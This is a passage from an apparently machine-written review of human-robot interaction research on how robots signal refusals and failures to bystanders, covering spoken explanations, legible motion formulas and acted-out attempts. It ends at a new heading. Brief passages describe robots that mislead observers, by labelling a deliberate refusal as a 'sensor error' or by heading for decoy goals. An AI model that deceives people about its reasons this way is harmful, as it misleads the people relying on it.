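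A robot can also soften a refusal by offering an alternative. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, a simulation for training and testing robots that can refuse. To model how refusals affect trust, Kuzmenko and Shvai surveyed 54 people, most of them aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. Participants read ten scenarios in which someone gives a robot a risky order, such as carrying a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either obeys, refuses and expresses worry that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers an alternative, such as fetching a dolly. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it expressed worry and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

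Every refusal in the survey's scenarios came with a reason, so the survey cannot show whether the explanation helped. It is still good evidence that people trust a robot more for declining a dangerous order than for obeying it. In the simulation, trust rises when the robot explains itself, but only because the formula for trust includes a bonus for explaining.

### Reasons that people believe

A reason has to be believable as well as polite. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied what they call phantom costs, the hidden motives and risks that people imagine when an offer seems too good. They had 292 Americans read about a person or a robot offering them a cookie, in some versions with two dollars for eating it. The explanation was always that the cookies were left over from a meal with friends.

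Participants found it fairly plausible that a person had just eaten cookies with friends (5.45 out of 7) but not that a robot had (2.75). The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted whoever made the offer and the less likely they were to accept. The researchers measured plausibility with a single question and did not vary it deliberately, so suspicious people may have doubted everything. An over-generous offer is also very different from a refusal. Still, the result is a reason to avoid excuses that would only be true of a person, such as "I'm tired". It does not rule out all human-sounding language, since Kuzmenko and Shvai's respondents gave high trust ratings to a robot that said it was worried.

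A true reason can also seem implausible because of where the listener is standing. If a parked van hides an approaching car, a pedestrian who hears "a car is coming" sees an empty road and may step out, thinking the robot is wrong. If the robot also says where the car is coming from, the pedestrian can check for it.

### Warning early or explaining afterwards

A machine can often determine, before anyone else notices, that it will not act. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared early warnings with explanations after the event. They showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and place it in a tray. An experimenter spoiled each attempt by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or putting the tray out of reach.

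The robot reported the problem in one of three ways. In the basic version, it failed and then said only that it could not complete its task. In the reactive version, it also spoke after failing, but named the step that had gone wrong, such as detecting the screw. In the proactive version, the software kept checking the assumptions behind the task. As soon as one proved false, the robot said which one and what it would therefore be unable to do. After each video, participants picked the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows the share who chose correctly.

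| What went wrong | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Most people preferred the proactive explanation (127, against 49 for the reactive one and 7 for the basic one). However, the proactive message was both earlier and more informative, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of timing and content. The content even seems to have affected how people judged the timing. The basic and reactive messages came at the same point, yet people rated the reactive message's timing as more appropriate (4.35 against 3.76 out of 7). One participant complained that the robot had stood still for quite a while and then given no explanation. The basic and reactive messages did about equally badly when people were asked whether the robot should have spoken sooner.

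The study thus offers stronger evidence for naming the cause than for speaking early. It also concerned failures, and the nearest equivalent among refusals is a robot that declines a task because it predicts it will fail. A robot at a kerb has a more practical reason to speak early, because bystanders, like the passengers in the airport hall, may wait only a few seconds.

A robot that explained every stop would soon annoy people, so it also needs a way to decide when to keep quiet. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people from universities about a household robot that does something unexpected. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is near the table, but it first goes to open the dishwasher because it can't do that with its hands full.

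With each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale, the odds that someone wanted an explanation rose by a factor of 3.3. The fitted equation implies that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want one, compared with about 89% of those at the middle of the scale. These estimates are rough because the 120 answers came from only 33 people.

The participants also rated how useful different explanations were, from 1 to 5. An explanation that named the key circumstance behind the action scored 4.38, and one that listed much of what the robot believed about the situation scored 3.88. Naming only the action scored 1.53, and naming only the overall goal scored 1.59. By analogy, "A car is coming" names the key circumstance, "I'm not crossing" names an action, and "I'm making a delivery" names a goal.

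Wang and colleagues turned the result on surprise into a procedure. For every action, the robot keeps a list of what the user would expect it to do next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it, so that it won't explain the same thing twice. Each user can have a separate list. Separate lists could work in a kitchen, but a robot on a pavement keeps meeting people it has no list for. It would have to use their location and the traffic signals to guess what they expect.

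Short explanations may be easier to follow than long ones, but the direct evidence is weak. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI* (Nair, Rossi and Rossi, 2023), people watched clips of a robot moving and folding cloth, put the clips in order and answered questions about what the robot intended. People who saw short captions throughout averaged 7.19 out of 8, those who saw none averaged 6.63 and those who saw detailed ones averaged 5.75. None of the differences was statistically significant, and two of the five groups had fewer than ten people.

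The captions also described what the robot was doing, such as "Folding the cloth", but not why. In one of the four videos, the cloth came unfolded and the robot had to change its plan, which is the closest any of them came to showing a refusal. For that video, people who saw short captions scored slightly lower than people who saw none (6.67 against 7.00). The highest score, 7.08, came from a group who saw a detailed caption only after the change of plan. These differences are too small to support a rule, but they don't suggest that a running commentary prepares people for a robot to stop doing what they expect.

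### Trust after an explained refusal

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a refusal directly in *When Robots Say No*. They had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner for about 20 minutes. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the player called the robot and it did not come, because it was helping someone out of the building. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy." The other half read that the robot could not come right now because it first had to help someone evacuate. In both groups, the robot came to help 30 seconds later.

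Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at intervals during the game:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, compared with only about halfway in the group without an explanation. The results were less clear on a longer trust questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 points without an explanation and by 5.8 points with one. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. The evidence for a better recovery therefore comes mainly from the single question that players answered during the game.

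The recovery also happened while the robot was working beside the player again. A bystander leaves after a few seconds and never sees the robot behave well later, so they would probably experience only the initial drop. For bystanders, an explanation is meant to prevent a dangerous mistake, and the experiment did not test whether explanations changed what people did.

Another experiment suggests that explaining a deliberate choice can restore trust only partly. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had people follow a human or robot partner on a simulated military mission. The partner's job was to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. People regained confidence in the partner's ability after either explanation,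 but they regained confidence in its goodwill and integrity only when it blamed an error. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

A refusal is a choice too, so this seems to conflict with the recovery that Webb and colleagues found. However, the two robots had very different priorities. One made its partner wait so it could rescue somebody, and the other put its partner in danger to save time. Explaining a choice may restore trust only if people approve of the priority behind it. People should find it easy to approve of stopping for a car, since it protects everyone at the crossing. The cause is also outside the robot, and Webb and colleagues cite an earlier navigation experiment in which explanations that pointed to external factors repaired trust best.

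If people forgive errors more readily than choices, manufacturers have a motive to present refusals as faults. The message "Sensor error" might annoy bystanders less than "I won't cross", but it would misstate the reason for stopping and could lead bystanders to make the dangerous mistake of treating a refusal as a breakdown.

### A seven-word budget

How much a robot can say depends on how soon the listener will reach the danger. The following calculation is an illustration with assumed numbers. A delivery robot is waiting at a kerb although the pedestrian light is green. A person 7 metres away is walking towards the crossing at 1.4 metres a second and will arrive in 5 seconds. A car that is not slowing down will get there at about the same time. If the walker needs 2 seconds in total to notice the voice and react to it, 3 seconds remain for speech. At 2.5 words a second, that is enough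 for about seven words. In general:

words = 2.5 × (distance ÷ walking speed − 2)

| Walker's distance | Time until arrival | Time for speech | Whole words that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.1 s | 0.1 s | 0 |
| 4 m | 2.9 s | 0.9 s | 2 |
| 5 m | 3.6 s | 1.6 s | 3 |
| 7 m | 5.0 s | 3.0 s | 7 |
| 10 m | 7.1 s | 5.1 s | 12 |

Most of the replies from the experiments would take too long to say here. The 18-word explanation in the firefighting game would take just over 7 seconds. Hanson and colleagues' norm reason about hot coffee would take almost as long, and adding the capacity reason brings the reply to about 40 words, or 16 seconds. "I'm busy" takes less than a second but gives the walker no information about the car.

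One refusal that fits is "Car coming from left. I'm staying here." The hazard comes first because traffic noise may drown out the rest, and "car coming" is useful on its own, while "I'm staying here" hardly is. From the second sentence, the walker learns that the robot has stopped on purpose and is not about to move off. An opening "sorry" would use up one of the seven words.

The sentence omits that the car is about to run a red light, so a walker who looks at the green pedestrian signal may think the robot has made a mistake. It also omits how certain the detection is, how soon the car will arrive and when it will be safe to cross, and the walker has to work out that they should stop. "Left" is ambiguous because the car is on the right for someone approaching from the opposite pavement. If people may be coming from both sides, "Car coming. I'm staying here" is safer and two words shorter.

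The longer the software takes to find or phrase the reason, the fewer words the robot has time to say. The method that searches a behaviour tree takes half a second on average, which shortens the message by about one word. A language model that takes 2 seconds shortens it by five, leaving only "car coming". The robot could gain time by speaking when the walker is still 10 metres away, but the earlier it speaks, the more likely the car is to brake or turn and make the warning wrong.

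The robot should stop saying "car coming" once the car has passed. If the kerb is also too high for its wheels, it can then say so, and someone who stops to help will have time to listen to more than seven words.

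## How movement reveals what a robot intends

A walker three metres from the crossing will get there before the robot can say anything useful, but they can see how it is moving without waiting for it to speak. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021) observed in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* that most robots in shopping malls, airports and on pavements can plan their paths around people but are not designed to communicate with pedestrians. People still read intentions into how these robots move, turn and stop.

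Researchers have mostly studied whether onlookers can tell where a moving robot is heading. A robot that refuses to act isn't heading anywhere, so these findings only partly apply to it.

### Legible and predictable motion

When a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, the most efficient route is a straight line. An onlooker who knows that the arm is reaching for the right-hand bottle will expect this route, but one who doesn't know will learn little from the start of it, because a reach for the left-hand bottle would begin almost the same way. If the arm swings out to the right instead, it takes a longer route, but the onlooker can tell early which bottle it is reaching for.

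*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines the two properties separately. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer can infer the goal from it quickly and confidently. Roboticists had tended to assume that predictable motion would also be legible. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People try to write legibly for others but use their usual scrawl in a diary, where a friend would expect it.

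To test the distinction, they recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target, and were scored on speed and correctness combined. The direct path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. Participants identified the target better with the exaggerated path, scoring 6.75 against 5.73 with the direct one. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both effects were small, accounting for about 2% of the variation.

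For HERB, the direct path was no more predictable than the exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another thought it would use the other object as a prop to push against. Bystanders may disagree just as much about what is normal for a delivery robot, and it is hard to design a robot's movements around their expectations without knowing them.

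### The observer's belief

To plan legible motion, a robot needs an estimate of what an observer will conclude from it. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, write this belief as a probability:

P(g | motion) = exp(−C(motion, g) / λ) ÷ Σ exp(−C(motion, g′) / λ)

- g is one possible intent, such as "pass on the left". g′ stands in turn for every intent the observer considers, including g.
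- P(g | motion) is the probability the observer gives to g after seeing the motion.
- C(motion, g) is the cost of the motion for a robot with intent g. It is low if the motion is a sensible way to carry out g and high if it is a wasteful one.
- exp is the exponential function. Here it turns each cost into a positive weight, which is smaller the higher the cost.
- Σ adds up the weights of all the intents, so that the probabilities sum to 1.
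- λ, the Greek letter lambda, stands for the observer's inattention. The larger it is, the less the differences in cost affect the belief.

The denominator is the same for every intent, so the formula is often shortened to P(g | motion) ∝ exp(−C(motion, g) / λ), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

In Dragan and Srinivasa's version, the relevant cost is in effect the detour, which is the cost of the path so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing, minus the lowest possible cost of the whole route from the start. Suppose the hand started 10 cm from both bottles and has moved 4 cm, so that it is now 6.2 cm from the right-hand bottle and 8 cm from the left-hand one. Its detour is 0.2 cm if it is going right and 2 cm if it is going left. With cost in centimetres and λ = 1, the observer's belief that the hand is going to the right-hand bottle is 0.86.

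The formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(g | motion) ∝ P(motion | g) × P(g)

P(motion | g) is the probability that a robot with intent g would move in this way, and P(g) is how likely the observer considered g beforehand. The shortened formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that a robot becomes exponentially less likely to choose a motion as its cost rises, so P(motion | g) ∝ exp(−C(motion, g) / λ). The second is that the observer initially considers every intent equally likely, so P(g) drops out.

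Now let g* be the robot's real intent. Predictable motion maximises P(motion | g*), so the robot simply picks the motion with the lowest C(motion, g*), and no other intent enters the calculation. Legible motion maximises P(g* | motion), which also depends on how well the motion fits every other intent. The odds of the real intent against any one rival are:

P(g* | motion) ÷ P(rival | motion) = exp((C(motion, rival) − C(motion, g*)) / λ)

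How clearly a motion shows the robot's goal depends only on how much better it suits that goal than the alternative. Swinging out to the right makes the arm's path slightly less efficient for reaching its own target, but reduces the path's efficiency for reaching the other target by more. Sometimes the same motion is both the most predictable and the most legible. Goyal and colleagues point out that in a corridor, the efficient path to one end makes no sense for a robot heading to the other, so driving straight ahead achieves both.

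### Three readings of a robot at a kerb

The formula can also describe, with some stretching, a robot that will not cross. In this invented example, an onlooker considers three explanations: the robot is waiting for a hazard to pass, it is broken, or it is yielding to the onlooker. The formula's cost term is how odd the robot's movement would be under each explanation.

| Movement | | Waiting for a hazard | Broken | Yielding to you |
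|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Cost | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| | Belief, attentive (λ = 1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| | Belief, distracted (λ = 5) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Backing away from the kerb | Cost | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| | Belief, attentive (λ = 1) | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | Belief, distracted (λ = 5) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Standing still suits a waiting robot and a broken one equally well, so an onlooker cannot tell them apart, even by paying closer attention. As λ approaches zero, the probability that the robot is yielding falls to zero, but the probabilities that it is waiting or broken settle at 0.5 each. A broken robot would be unlikely to back away, so if the robot does, the odds that it is waiting rather than broken rise to 20 to 1, though only to 1.8 to 1 for a distracted onlooker.

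For a waiting robot, standing still and backing away each have a cost of 1, so they are equally predictable, but backing away is more legible. If backing away had a cost of 2, it would be less predictable than standing still but still more legible, at 0.79 compared with 0.47.

Timing also affects how clearly a motion shows intent. Dragan and Srinivasa score a motion by averaging the observer's belief in the real intent over time, with more weight on the early part. If the weight falls steadily to zero, the first half of the motion counts for three quarters of the score. Suppose an attentive onlooker's belief is 0.91 while the robot is backing away and 0.47 while it stands still. A robot that backs away in the first half and then stands still scores 0.80, while one that stands still first and then backs away scores 0.58.

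These figures assume that the onlooker starts out thinking each explanation equally likely. Someone who has often seen stranded delivery robots would need stronger evidence from a robot's movement to be convinced that it was not broken. They might start out 60% sure that it was broken, with 20% for each of the other explanations. After watching the robot stand still, they would be 73% sure that it was broken. If it backed away, they would be 83% sure that it was waiting.

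However, experience with a robot does not always affect people in the obvious direction. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes, and corrected it by hand when they thought it was about to go wrong. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of its 64 attempts. People tended to let the less competent robot's mistakes pass and to correct the more competent one when it didn't need it, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The study measured people's actions, not their beliefs, so it doesn't refute the formula, but a designer could not have predicted those actions from the robot's success rate alone.

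The most doubtful number in the table is the 4 for a yielding robot that backs away. *Back-off*, a study from the Technical University of Munich, treats standing still as a poor way for a robot to show that it is giving way, and develops a backward movement to show this to pedestrians at a bottleneck. In a video study with 167 people, the movement was more legible than three other ways of moving. If the number in the table is 1 instead of 4, the attentive onlooker's beliefs become 0.49 for waiting, 0.02 for broken and 0.49 for yielding. Backing away still makes a breakdown seem very unlikely, but the onlooker may now take it to mean "after you" and walk out in front of the car.

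A robot that backs off at a bottleneck frees the space a pedestrian needs, but a pedestrian at a kerb can usually cross without the space the robot occupies. Backing off may therefore seem less courteous at a kerb, and a designer would have to test it there before relying on it.

### When exaggeration looks like a fault

The calculation has no built-in limit on exaggeration. In Dragan and Srinivasa's example with two goals, each further step of the calculation pushes the path further from the goal the robot is not heading for. Real observers eventually stop comparing the two goals and wonder what is going on. The researchers therefore limited how far the path could stray from what people expect.

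An experiment with videos of a moving dot compared seven caps on how much less efficient the dot's path could be than the direct one, from no added inefficiency to a great deal. Usable answers came from 297 people. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. It did not fall even at 320, apparently because many people guessed straight away and others waited for the end. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path and had to name the goal. They did better and were more confident with a cap of 40 than with either the direct path or a cap of 320. With a cap of 320, they were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

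Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people might also conclude that such a robot is malfunctioning. The follow-up did not measure this, but it would be the worst conclusion for people to draw from a refusal. A delivery robot that rolls back half a metre may look cautious, but one that retreats three metres and swings round may look more broken than if it had never moved.

A designer would therefore want to choose the degree of exaggeration. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a motion generator with a setting for this, from −1 (deliberately ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). In simulated reaching tasks, the motion changed smoothly as they adjusted the setting. They ran no trials with people, so it is unknown whether an onlooker would notice the difference between, say, 0.5 and 0.8.

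### Showing the side instead of the destination

Most of this work treats a robot's intent as its destination. But a pedestrian who meets a robot head-on in a corridor mainly needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues tested whether showing the passing side works better than showing the destination.

They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory. Forty-five people, mostly in their early twenties, walked up and down it putting stickers on an easel at each end, while a slim wheeled robot drove the other way at 0.33 metres a second. In each of five trials, the robot followed a different strategy:

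- Destination: it made its end of the hallway as clear as possible.
- Fixed side: it steered clearly to the left or right, which the researchers had picked at random.
- Adaptive side: it steered to whichever side the person seemed less likely to take.
- Social momentum: it exaggerated whichever passing side was already emerging from the two parties' movements.
- No signalling: it only avoided collisions and made progress.

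Participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. After the main analysis, the researchers added two measures from motion-tracking data. The first is how many seconds before their closest approach the participant and robot were on course to pass safely, with at least 0.8 metres between their centres. The second is how much of the collision avoidance the robot did.

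| Strategy | Competence | Discomfort | Seconds in hand | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 18% |
| No signalling | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 9% |

Showing the robot's destination was no better than showing nothing, and participants complained that the robot "ignored my location" when it used this strategy. Social momentum scored 1.13 points higher on competence than the destination strategy and settled the encounter about a second and a half sooner. People also walked more smoothly, as measured by their average acceleration, with all three passing-side strategies than when the robot showed its destination or nothing.

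It is less certain that people did better because they understood the robot. Participants' ratings of whether they could tell quickly and accurately where it was going did not differ significantly between the strategies. A robot that steers to one side early also physically clears the path, so the predicted gap would widen even if the walker had inferred nothing. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that clear signalling and making room are hard to separate here.

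The researchers have some evidence against another explanation, that the robot succeeded by following the local custom about which side to pass on. Overall, 69% of encounters ended on the same side. With the fixed-side strategy, the researchers had chosen the side at random, so only 51% did, but the strategy still settled encounters about a second earlier than no signalling.

When a robot refuses to move, it matters which intent it shows. A delivery robot at a kerb could make it clear that it is heading for the house across the road, yet the person beside it still wouldn't know whether it will set off in the next five seconds.

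### Walkers with their minds elsewhere

In the kerb example, distraction lowers belief in the correct reading from 0.91 to 0.48. In a second study, Goyal and colleagues tested whether distraction also reduces the benefit of legible motion in practice. A new group of 45 people did the sticker task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The researchers compared this group with the undistracted walkers from the first study, using only social momentum, the adaptive side and no signalling.

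The distraction worked, as the distracted group rated the mental demand at 8.58 on a scale from 1 to 21, against 4.14 for the undistracted group, and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres a second against 1.11. The distracted group's ratings of the robot no longer differed significantly between strategies, but their movements still did. With social momentum, the person and the robot were on course to pass each other safely by 2.35 seconds before their closest approach, compared with 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds with no signalling.

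They also walked more smoothly with social momentum than with no signalling. The average difference in acceleration was 0.12 metres per second squared at a slow pace, 0.19 at a medium pace and 0.25 at a brisk pace. Among undistracted walkers, the difference was clear only at a brisk pace, where it was 0.17. This pattern is tentative because the overall statistical test for it was not significant.

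The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence that it helped either group more. They suggest that distracted walkers respond to motion at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what the robot intends, which would also explain why their ratings didn't change.

A refusal may not work as well. The hallway robot signalled by getting out of the way, which helps a person engrossed in a phone even if they don't notice it. When a robot stays at a kerb because a car is coming, staying there doesn't remove the danger, so it helps only someone who notices and infers the reason. The hallway robot was also slow, and participants met it repeatedly after a practice round, while a bystander at a crossing may be seeing such a robot for the first time.

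### People watching from different places

So far this section has assumed one observer with a clear view. But on a pavement, one person may be standing beside the robot while another comes round a parked van and sees it only after it has stopped. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a motion planner for several observers who each see part of the path. The planner scores the motion separately for each person, counting only the stretch that person can see, and then takes a weighted sum of the scores.

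In one simulation, an observer could see only part of the area. The path that would have been most legible to someone who saw everything scored 0.33 for this observer because it largely missed the visible part. A straight line scored 0.44 because it went through the visible part, and the new planner's path scored 0.45. The gain over the straight line is tiny, and the observer was a formula rather than a person. Still, the first path's low score shows that an expressive movement doesn't help someone who can't see it.

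Even a person with an unobstructed view may be at a bad angle to notice a robot backing up. A robot that backs straight away from someone changes little in their field of vision, while a person at the side sees it move across the background. In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, Reinhardt and Bengler (2021) argue from earlier research on perception that the legibility of a backward movement depends on both the robot's size and the observer's perspective.

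Adding up the scores can also hide the fact that one person is poorly informed. Suppose a quick retreat from the kerb gives the person beside the robot a belief of 0.91 that it is waiting for a hazard, but ends before the person behind the van comes into view, leaving that person's belief at 0.47. A slower retreat that both can partly see gives each of them 0.68. The quick retreat has the higher total, 1.38 to 1.36, but it is the wrong choice if the person coming round the van is the one about to step into the road. A planner could give that person more weight, which Yammanuru and colleagues' formula allows, or try to raise the lowest belief in the group.

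The planner can also give negative weights to observers who should not learn what the robot intends. The robot then hides from them or heads for a decoy goal first. Movement can thus mislead as effectively as speech. If a robot lost contact with its operator and backed away from the kerb as if avoiding a car, its movement would be an unfaithful explanation.

### Showing a belief and how sure it is

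A robot's refusal is based on a belief, such as that a car will not stop, and that belief may be wrong or uncertain. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether movement can reveal a different kind of belief, a robot arm's guess about which object a person wants. The person, who has a motor impairment, steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot uses its guess to help. If the arm takes the shortest path, the person often can't tell whether it has guessed correctly, so they keep steering.

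Their method chooses each small movement by how near it brings the arm to the guessed object and how strongly it indicates that object over its closest rival. The second criterion is the logarithm of the ratio between the two objects' probabilities. For the kerb robot at λ = 1, the equivalent figure would be 0 for standing still and 3 for backing away.

Twenty people tried a simulated version with two objects close together. The researchers paused each attempt halfway through and asked whether the robot had understood and which object was its target.

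| | Ordinary help | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the object it had guessed | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary help, people named the object little better than chance. The strongest setting seemed the most intuitive but made collaboration no better than the medium one, and some participants found it too assertive. In a further test with a real arm and 15 people, legible help reduced joystick effort by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. These effects are far larger than those in Dragan and Srinivasa's videos. The participants knew there were only two objects and which one they wanted, so they could read the robot's guess much more easily than a stranger could read the intent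 of a robot at a kerb.

The robot shows its confidence by how much control it takes. Near the object, the joystick accounts for 60% of the movement when the robot's confidence in its guess is 60% or lower. The joystick's share falls to 40% at 80% confidence and to 20% at full confidence. The person steering can feel the arm grow firmer, but an onlooker can't. The researchers also didn't ask participants how confident they thought the robot was, so the results show that people could read its guess but don't show whether they could read its confidence.

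A robot that refuses to act would have to show bystanders how confident it is. It might retreat briskly if it were nearly certain about the car and edge back if it were not, but people could easily mistake the slow retreat for sluggishness or a weak battery. Liu and colleagues also warn, though they did not test this, that legible motion may make a robot's mistake harder to ignore when the robot is confident and wrong. For example, a robot that mistook a reflection in a shop window for a car would back away as convincingly as it would from a real one.

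### Not going, for whatever reason

A robot can show that it is not about to cross by stopping well short of the kerb, rolling back or turning its wheels away, because a robot about to set off would be unlikely to do any of these. This already helps drivers who are waiting for it to clear the crossing and anyone who was planning to follow it over.

The theory fits less well when the rival explanation is a breakdown. It assumes that the observer expects the robot to pursue some goal efficiently. A broken robot isn't pursuing a goal, so the costs in the "broken" column can't be based on efficiency and are guesses about what faulty robots look like. A fault can also make a robot roll backwards. An onlooker who has seen that happen would give the movement a lower cost than 4, and would treat the retreat as weaker evidence that the robot is refusing to act.

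The cause is even harder to show. The three readings at the kerb left out other reasons for not crossing, such as a kerb too high for the robot's wheels or a wait for instructions from its operator. Backing away fits both as well as it fits a hazard, so its cost is 1 for all three of these reasons and still 4 for "broken" and "yielding". At λ = 1, an onlooker who considers all five possibilities is 97% sure that the robot is staying put for a reason of its own, but their belief that the reason is a hazard falls from 0.91 to 0.32.

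A larger or more graceful retreat will not raise that figure, because it fits all three reasons equally well. Similarly, pedestrians can infer from a car's early braking that it is going to stop, but not why. A bystander who infers the wrong reason may walk into the path of the car or lift the robot into that path. To tell the reasons apart, people would need to see a movement that makes sense for only one of them, such as the robot turning to face the oncoming car.

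## Movement and gesture that show why a robot will not act

If a robot arm stops after gripping a cup that is too heavy to lift, an onlooker could think its software has crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had the arm mimic the lift instead. The hand keeps hold of the cup, which stays on the table, while the elbow rises as the hand would have in a successful lift. This movement makes little sense unless the robot is trying and failing to lift something.

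### Acting out the attempt

The software starts from the place where the hand got stuck, x_f, and the place it should have reached, x_d. The difference between them is the movement the hand could not make, for example 20 cm straight up. The software then looks for a series of arm postures in which the hand never leaves x_f and the arm hits nothing, while the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the missing movement. In symbols, it minimises

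c(ξ) + (1/λ) × Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

- ξ, the Greek letter xi, is the series of postures, and ξₜ is the posture at moment t.
- c(ξ) is low if the other parts of the robot imitate the missing movement well.
- Σ adds up the squared changes in posture from each moment to the next, so jerky movements cost more.
- λ sets the balance between imitation and smoothness. It has nothing to do with the observer's inattention in the formula for legible motion.

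The researchers tried several versions of c. The one that worked best was

c(ξ) = −Σ ‖v‖ × ‖x_d − x_f‖ × (cos θ)ᵏ

Here v is the distance and direction that one part of the robot moves, θ is the angle between v and the missing movement, and Σ adds up the results for the elbow, shoulder and base. A higher k makes direction matter more than distance.

In the 20 cm lift, to use invented figures, an elbow that rises 10 cm straight up contributes −200 whatever the value of k. If it moves 16 cm at an angle of 45 degrees, it contributes −226 when k is 1 but only −113 when k is 3. Lower is better, so the software would choose the diagonal movement when k is 1 and the vertical one when k is 3. When k was set to 1, the real software overdid the lift and twisted the elbow inwards. The researchers used 3 for the videos in their experiments.

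Some more obvious approaches failed. When the software copied how each part of the arm would move in a successful push, the robot swung to the left, because the elbow moves inwards as an arm extends. When it copied the joint angles of a successful lift, the elbow went down.

The robot performs the attempt, returns to the posture in which it got stuck, and repeats this twice. In two preliminary tests with 60 people each, participants found the goal and the cause clearer with three attempts than with one, and clearest when the attempt was faster than the return.

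### Does the attempt reveal the cause?

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot that could not do one of five tasks: lift a heavy cup, open a locked cabinet, turn a locked door handle, or push an immovable object forwards or sideways. Half saw the acted-out attempt, while the others saw the robot repeat its failed action, backing away and returning to the same point three times.

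Participants described the goal and the cause in their own words and then ranked lists of possible answers. With the acted-out attempt, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% for the repeated failure. The true cause had a mean rank of 1.98 with the acted-out attempt and 3.02 with the repeated failure. Random guessing in a list of five would give an average of 3, so people seem to have learned almost nothing about the cause from the repeated failure. The list also included "not strong enough", which the researchers counted as plausible because nobody could tell whether the cup was heavy or the arm was weak. If people put that answer and the true cause in the top two places in random order, the true cause would have an average rank of 1.5.

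The wrong causes on the list were a breakdown, not knowing how to do the task, and waiting for permission. On average, people rated these as less likely after seeing the attempt. Waiting for permission is the closest of the three to a refusal, so the attempt seems to show that the robot cannot act rather than that it will not. However, Kwon and colleagues do not report the ratings for waiting for permission separately.

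Planning the attempt took half a second on average when the base stayed still and a few seconds when it could move, which is quick enough for a robot holding a cup. However, the method covers only tasks in which the hand cannot move to where it should go. It can show that something is too heavy or stuck, but not that the robot is refusing because it perceives a danger or is following a rule.

At a kerb, an acted-out attempt could be dangerous. A delivery robot could press its front wheels against a high kerb and rock its body forwards to show that it can't climb it. If it made the same movements because a car was coming, people would think it was trying to cross and needed a push. Participants in Kwon and colleagues' study said they were more willing to help the robot that acted out its attempt, but that willingness is useful only when helping is safe.

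### A shake of the head

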